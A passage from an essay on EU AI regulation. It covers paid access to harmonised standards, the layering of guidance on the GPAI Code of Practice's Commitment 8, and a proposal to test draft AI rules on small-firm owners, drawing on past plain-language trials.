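The presumption of conformity helps only firms that can read the standard. European standards bodies usually sell their standards, and the Commission's original request for AI standards covered ten subjects. If a firm needed ten documents at €150 each, it would pay €1,500 before starting the work they describe. That is trivial for a large developer but noticeable for a ten-person firm, whose owner would also have to buy a standard before knowing whether it was useful.

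In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested them, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these four.

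The ruling concerned requests for documents that the European Commission holds. It didn't make all standards free to download or decide whether copyright protects them. The dispute continued in 2024, when ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose international standards Europe often adopts, went to the EU's General Court to challenge the European Commission's release of standards.

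The standards bodies' concern is reasonable, because sales help pay for their work. If the EU wants standards to be free, it may have to replace some of that income. Free read-only access would be a cheaper compromise, since large companies would probably still pay for copies they can search and share. Access will become a more pressing issue for AI firms as more standards appear.

Access alone won't make a standard legible. Engineers write standards for other engineers, so an owner could get one for free and still need a consultant to apply it.

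### When the explanation needs explaining

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines the meaning of a single commitment in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the abstract, Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The developer must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, then recommends priorities and provides a detailed checklist.

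The Act imposes a duty to reduce systemic risk, the voluntary code explains how to meet it, the report explains the code, and the checklist condenses the report. Each document may well be clearer than the one before, but a careful compliance officer now has to compare all four and work out how much weight each one carries.

An extra explanation reduces the total work only if

*time saved on the original text > time spent finding, reading and checking the explanation.*

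The report may pass this test. The code's drafters expected at most 15 providers. If each spends ten hours on the report and saves thirty hours of internal debate, together they save a net 300 hours. A similar report for the Act's 200,000 hypothetical deployers would be much harder to justify. If only one in ten needed it but all spent an hour finding out whether they did, they would spend 200,000 hours before anyone saved any time.

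The checklist is probably the most useful part, because a reader can use it instead of the analysis. Guidance for small firms should also let readers skip the analysis and stop as soon as they have an answer. If officials repeatedly have to explain the same passage, they should consider amending it. The EU eventually amended "safety component", although this took a new law.

### Testing a draft on its readers

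Governments could find many of these problems earlier by testing draft rules on the people who will have to use them. Public consultation doesn't do this, because it attracts organisations with the time to respond, and they mostly say whether they like a rule. Some US agencies, including the environmental and workplace safety regulators, must hear from small businesses before proposing certain rules, but those discussions cover burdens and alternatives rather than whether a reader can apply the text.

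A trial of an AI rule could run like this:

1. Officials describe ten invented products, including some that are clearly covered, some that are clearly exempt and some near the boundary.
2. Several lawyers who know the draft classify the products separately. If they disagree, the drafters revise the text before showing it to anyone else.
3. Researchers recruit small-firm owners and randomly give each of them one of two versions of the rule, with the guidance that would accompany it.
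4. The owners decide which products the rule covers and what it requires. They also rate how sure they are.
5. The drafters revise the worst passages and repeat the trial with new readers.

Diver's experiment measures clarity, ease of application and fit. The ratings add a fourth measure, the share of owners who are sure of a wrong answer. Suppose that with one draft, 70 per cent of owners answer correctly and 25 per cent are sure of a wrong answer. With a second draft, 65 per cent answer correctly, 5 per cent are sure of a wrong answer, and 30 per cent know they need help. The second draft scores lower but may be safer, because unsure owners are more likely to contact the help desk.

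The trial needs more readers than most of the plain-language studies had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from *p₁* to *p₂*, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need roughly

*readers per version = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².*

A test needs about 166 readers per version to detect a better draft that raises the share of correct answers on one product from 50 to 65 per cent, but only 55 if the share rises to 75 per cent. Smaller groups are still useful for finding confusing passages, since drafters can learn a lot from watching five or ten people struggle with the same sentence.

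A few governments have tested the wording of laws and official forms. In 2000, Canada's justice department commissioned tests of plain-language draft sections of the Employment Insurance Act, and Australia tested parts of its Corporations Law on likely users in the 1990s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ran one of the largest trials before finalising its mortgage forms in 2013. It tested 858 consumers in 20 places, and those with the new forms gave about 29 per cent more correct answers than those with the old ones. Testing might improve an AI rule less, because the owner of an AI firm has to decide which legal category a product belongs to, which is harder than understanding the numbers on a mortgage form.

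Testing can't cover everything in a bill. Legislators often agree on amendments shortly before a vote, and some wording is vague because a clearer version would lose support. Officials could focus on testing the clauses that determine who is covered, and retest them if legislators amend them. They would usually have time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, for example, and it was adopted in June 2024. Schnitzer and colleagues also needed only 78 employees at one company to find that people struggled with the question about product-safety law.
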